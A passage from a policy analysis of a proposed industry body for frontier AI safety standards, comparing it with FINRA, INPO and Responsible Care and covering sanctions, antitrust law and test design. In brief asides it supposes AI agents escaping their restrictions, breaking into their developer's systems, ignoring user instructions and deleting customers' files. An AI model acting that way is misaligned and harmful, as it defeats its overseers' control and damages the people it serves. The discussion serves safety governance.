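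The signatories of the White House Accord have earlier deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore set its own minimum standards, and will choose an auditor before the industry has agreed on what an auditor should know.

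### Four gaps a common body could fill

The Frontier Model Forum already brings the main developers together, but companies can use or ignore its technical reports. The Authority would differ mainly if it could test models or impose requirements on its members. 李 describes the Authority as an attempt to create a body with more power to enforce standards. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another institution.

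A common body could set thresholds, for instance by deciding that every member should compare its models with the tools of 2021 and count a student with a science degree as a novice. The reported plan, which is to work out how each company carries out its existing promises, may not go that far. It could produce one way of checking those promises while leaving them different from company to company.

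The body could also keep a record of developers' decisions. If OpenAI treated a model as dangerous because the company could not rule out a capability, the body could publish the reasons and ask the next developer with similar results to follow the decision or explain why its own case differed. This would give developers a reason to take account of one another's decisions, which they now lack.

A common qualification for auditors would make audits easier to compare. It could specify what auditors must examine and whether they must repeat a company's own tests. The industry body could withdraw the qualification from audit firms that were too lenient.

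Sanctions are harder to design because a small penalty can become an ordinary business cost. Suppose a developer gains $20 million by releasing a model a month early without the required tests, and the body detects one such breach in four. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. The Authority's founders have announced no penalties, and Stan notes that reports of the plan set out no enforcement powers. Expulsion would matter only if customers, insurers or governments valued membership.

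### FINRA, INPO and Responsible Care

Three older arrangements show how much these choices matter. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), their industry's safety body, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. Its American version dates from the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

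| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the American public, because the law requires it | All operators of American commercial reactors | Members of the industry's main trade association |
| Outside pressure | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | A federal regulator oversees the same plants, and an insurer uses INPO's ratings | No supervisor for the programme |
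| Checks | Inspections and investigations | Visits by INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly members' own assessments |
| Cost of falling short | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A poor rating that other chief executives see, and higher premiums | No explicit penalty |
| Public record | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' histories | Very little | Mostly totals for the industry |

FINRA has the strongest formal powers, but critics still find it lenient. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

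FINRA's public records let outsiders measure misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. This doesn't show how advisers would behave without FINRA, but a similar public record for AI companies would let researchers check whether the same developers kept breaking the same rules.

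INPO relies more on embarrassment and money. It inspects and rates each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn one another's ratings, and an insurer that the operators own uses them in setting premiums. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Every operator had joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

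Even this system needed the regulator's backing. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO privately criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. They changed little until 1987, when the regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

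Responsible Care had no comparable regulator backing its codes, and not every firm belonged to it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox could therefore compare members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,000 factories from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register to which factories report the chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release. They counted a firm as improving if its factories' emissions fell relative to that estimate.

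King and Lenox found no sign that joining made firms improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms chose whether to join, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Some members may already have made the easiest cuts, and others may have joined for the reputation without planning to do much. But the result makes it hard to argue that the codes alone were working.

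Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that plants in Responsible Care released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it, but they also found that membership reduced accidents. One explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI body without sanctions might be better at preventing models from breaking into their developer's own systems than at preventing people from using models to harm others. The trade association added compulsory outside certification to the programme in the 2000s.

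People usually describe the planned Authority as a FINRA for AI, but without government supervision or announced penalties, it would initially be more like Responsible Care. It could borrow from INPO, though nuclear operators had advantages that AI companies lack. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories in the 1980s, so they could share their failures without helping a rival win customers. The law also requires them to carry insurance, which gives the insurer's prices more influence over them.

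The SEC's role looks hard to fill for now. President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. But he chose Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, to lead his AI task force, and Clayton has pointed to finance as a field where regulators and companies developed risk models together.

### The case for one standard

A single standard would let a hospital, an insurer or a government directly compare two models' test results. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' envoy for digital technologies, made a similar argument in October. He called for certified auditors and for minimum standards for AI tests like those in accounting, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

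A common standard could also keep companies from losing business by being careful. Developers now have clauses that let them relax their safeguards in response to a rival's release. If every member had to finish the same tests before release, a company would not lose customers to other members by taking the time to test. It would also no longer have to guess what its rivals were doing before deciding whether to keep an expensive safeguard.

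This protection works only if the important rivals are members. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Access to the American market would give them some reason to comply, but a developer that publishes a model's weights elsewhere may not need permission to sell it in the United States. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model for its own use without seeking commercial approval.

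Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. In his view, voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". More than 20 countries and the European Union went further in September, calling for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation.

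### Weak minimums and barriers to entry

Companies that write a standard together have to agree on it, so on any disputed point, the company that a strict rule would burden most can hold out for a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI already differ on when a developer must stop work, and a compromise between them could easily contain no firm duty to stop. OpenAI could keep its stricter rule, but the rule would be harder to defend to investors once an industry body had declared something weaker sufficient. A developer could also cite the weaker standard in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

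Hassabis proposes an independent majority on the board, which would help as long as the companies couldn't cut the funding when they disliked a decision. The reported plan for the Authority doesn't cover the board's powers.

The cost of compliance can also keep competitors out. If the tests for one release cost $10 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a developer with $50 million spends 20%. Hassabis's exemption covers start-ups only until they build a frontier model, which is when they begin to compete with the companies that founded the body. A fee that rises with revenue would solve part of the problem.

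Hassabis wants developers to fix serious flaws discovered after release, but open-weight developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Requiring such fixes of every developer would in effect ban open weights. Because developers can't recall these models, there is also a stronger case for testing them before release.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules. Cohere has its own interest in weaker rules, since its framework contained only four of METR's nine elements, but Gomez's question about who takes part is still fair. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that open-weight developers in particular would have little say in standards they might later have to meet.

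### Could a common standard break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Four consumers have already used it to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

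A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court treated the argument as an objection to competition itself. Courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to delay their models the same way.

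Standards that leave companies free to compete are usually safer under antitrust law, but the process for setting them also has to be fair. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving rival plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later held that the leading steel producer could be liable under the Sherman Act. If the Authority's founders wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass, and could not justify it on safety grounds, an excluded developer might bring a similar claim.

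OpenAI thinks its present work needs no waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for one and that AI companies seemed to be asking for barriers to entry. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports, citing an unnamed source, that legislators have added it to the annual defence bill. This narrow exemption would help with incident reports, but probably not with an agreement to slow down. A body whose duties did not include the slowdown would face much less legal risk.

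### Meta's objection and the value of variety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for leaving safety to each company. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that he wrote on 15 September that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He argued that customers would avoid AI agents that ignored their instructions, and that companies would be liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking other companies to do the same.

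Zuckerberg's post opposed a coordinated slowdown but did not reject every kind of standard, although ETV Bharat presents it as a refusal to coordinate on safety standards. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice", and *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he thought other labs could simply use them too. Two weeks after the post, he signed the White House Accord, which lets each company write its own internal standards. Meta seems willing to make joint promises as long as no joint body decides whether it has kept them.

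His argument is strongest where a bad model harms the customer, because a company whose agent deletes a customer's files will soon lose that customer. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the person who wants help with an attack is a customer, and the victims are strangers who may have trouble proving that the model caused their injuries.

Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg also wants a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". This points to a better reason for variety. Nobody yet knows which tests find dangerous capabilities most reliably, and if everyone uses the same test, any danger it misses will go undetected.

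Suppose three companies build similar models with the same dangerous capability, each test has a 20% chance of missing it, and any company that finds it adds safeguards. If the companies share one test, there is a 20% chance that all three miss the capability. With three independent tests, that chance falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one company releases its model without safeguards |
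|---|---|
| One shared test | 20% |
| Three different tests, with results kept private | 49% |
| Three different tests, with every company acting on any warning | 0.8% |

In this example, the worst arrangement is for companies to use different tests without sharing warnings, because three separate tests give a dangerous model three chances to slip through, and an attacker needs only one such model. Different tests help when a warning at one company reaches the others and they act on it. The benefit would be smaller in practice than in the table, because companies hire from the same pool of experts and read the same research, so their tests are not fully independent.

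Acting on every warning would also mean restricting some harmless models. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, three independent tests will raise at least one false alarm about 27% of the time. Companies would need a way to examine the evidence behind a warning before they all restricted their models, and to do that they would have to define their results the same way.

### Differences worth keeping

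The calculation suggests that companies should use different test methods but report their results in the same terms. One developer could use laboratory trials to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, another could use expert interviews, and a third could use automated questions. If all three defined "novice" in the same way and named the same comparison year, each could learn what to look for from a surprising result at another. Hassabis's secret tests could be one method among several, which would make a flaw in them less dangerous.

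When companies define the same term differently, they create confusion and nobody learns anything from the difference. If two companies use "critical" for different levels of danger, no later evidence will show that one was right. A common vocabulary can still be badly chosen, but the body that maintains it can correct it once for everybody.

Thresholds are a harder case. A company with a strict threshold may show that strict safeguards are affordable, but a company with a loose one may cause a disaster before anyone learns much. A common minimum that companies were free to go beyond would keep most of the useful variety. The body could ask members that went further to publish the cost, so that it could raise the minimum when a stricter rule proved practical.

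Incident reports benefit most from a common standard. Three developers might each see an agent escape its restrictions once and treat it as an isolated fault, even though comparing the three reports would reveal a common cause. Lehane cited airlines as an example of competitors helping one another on safety. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons.

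AI developers could begin with a single form for incident reports. State laws will require large developers to collect much of the information anyway. Agreeing on the form would not require anyone to delay a model or reveal how to misuse one, and open-weight developers could use it without joining the body that wrote it.
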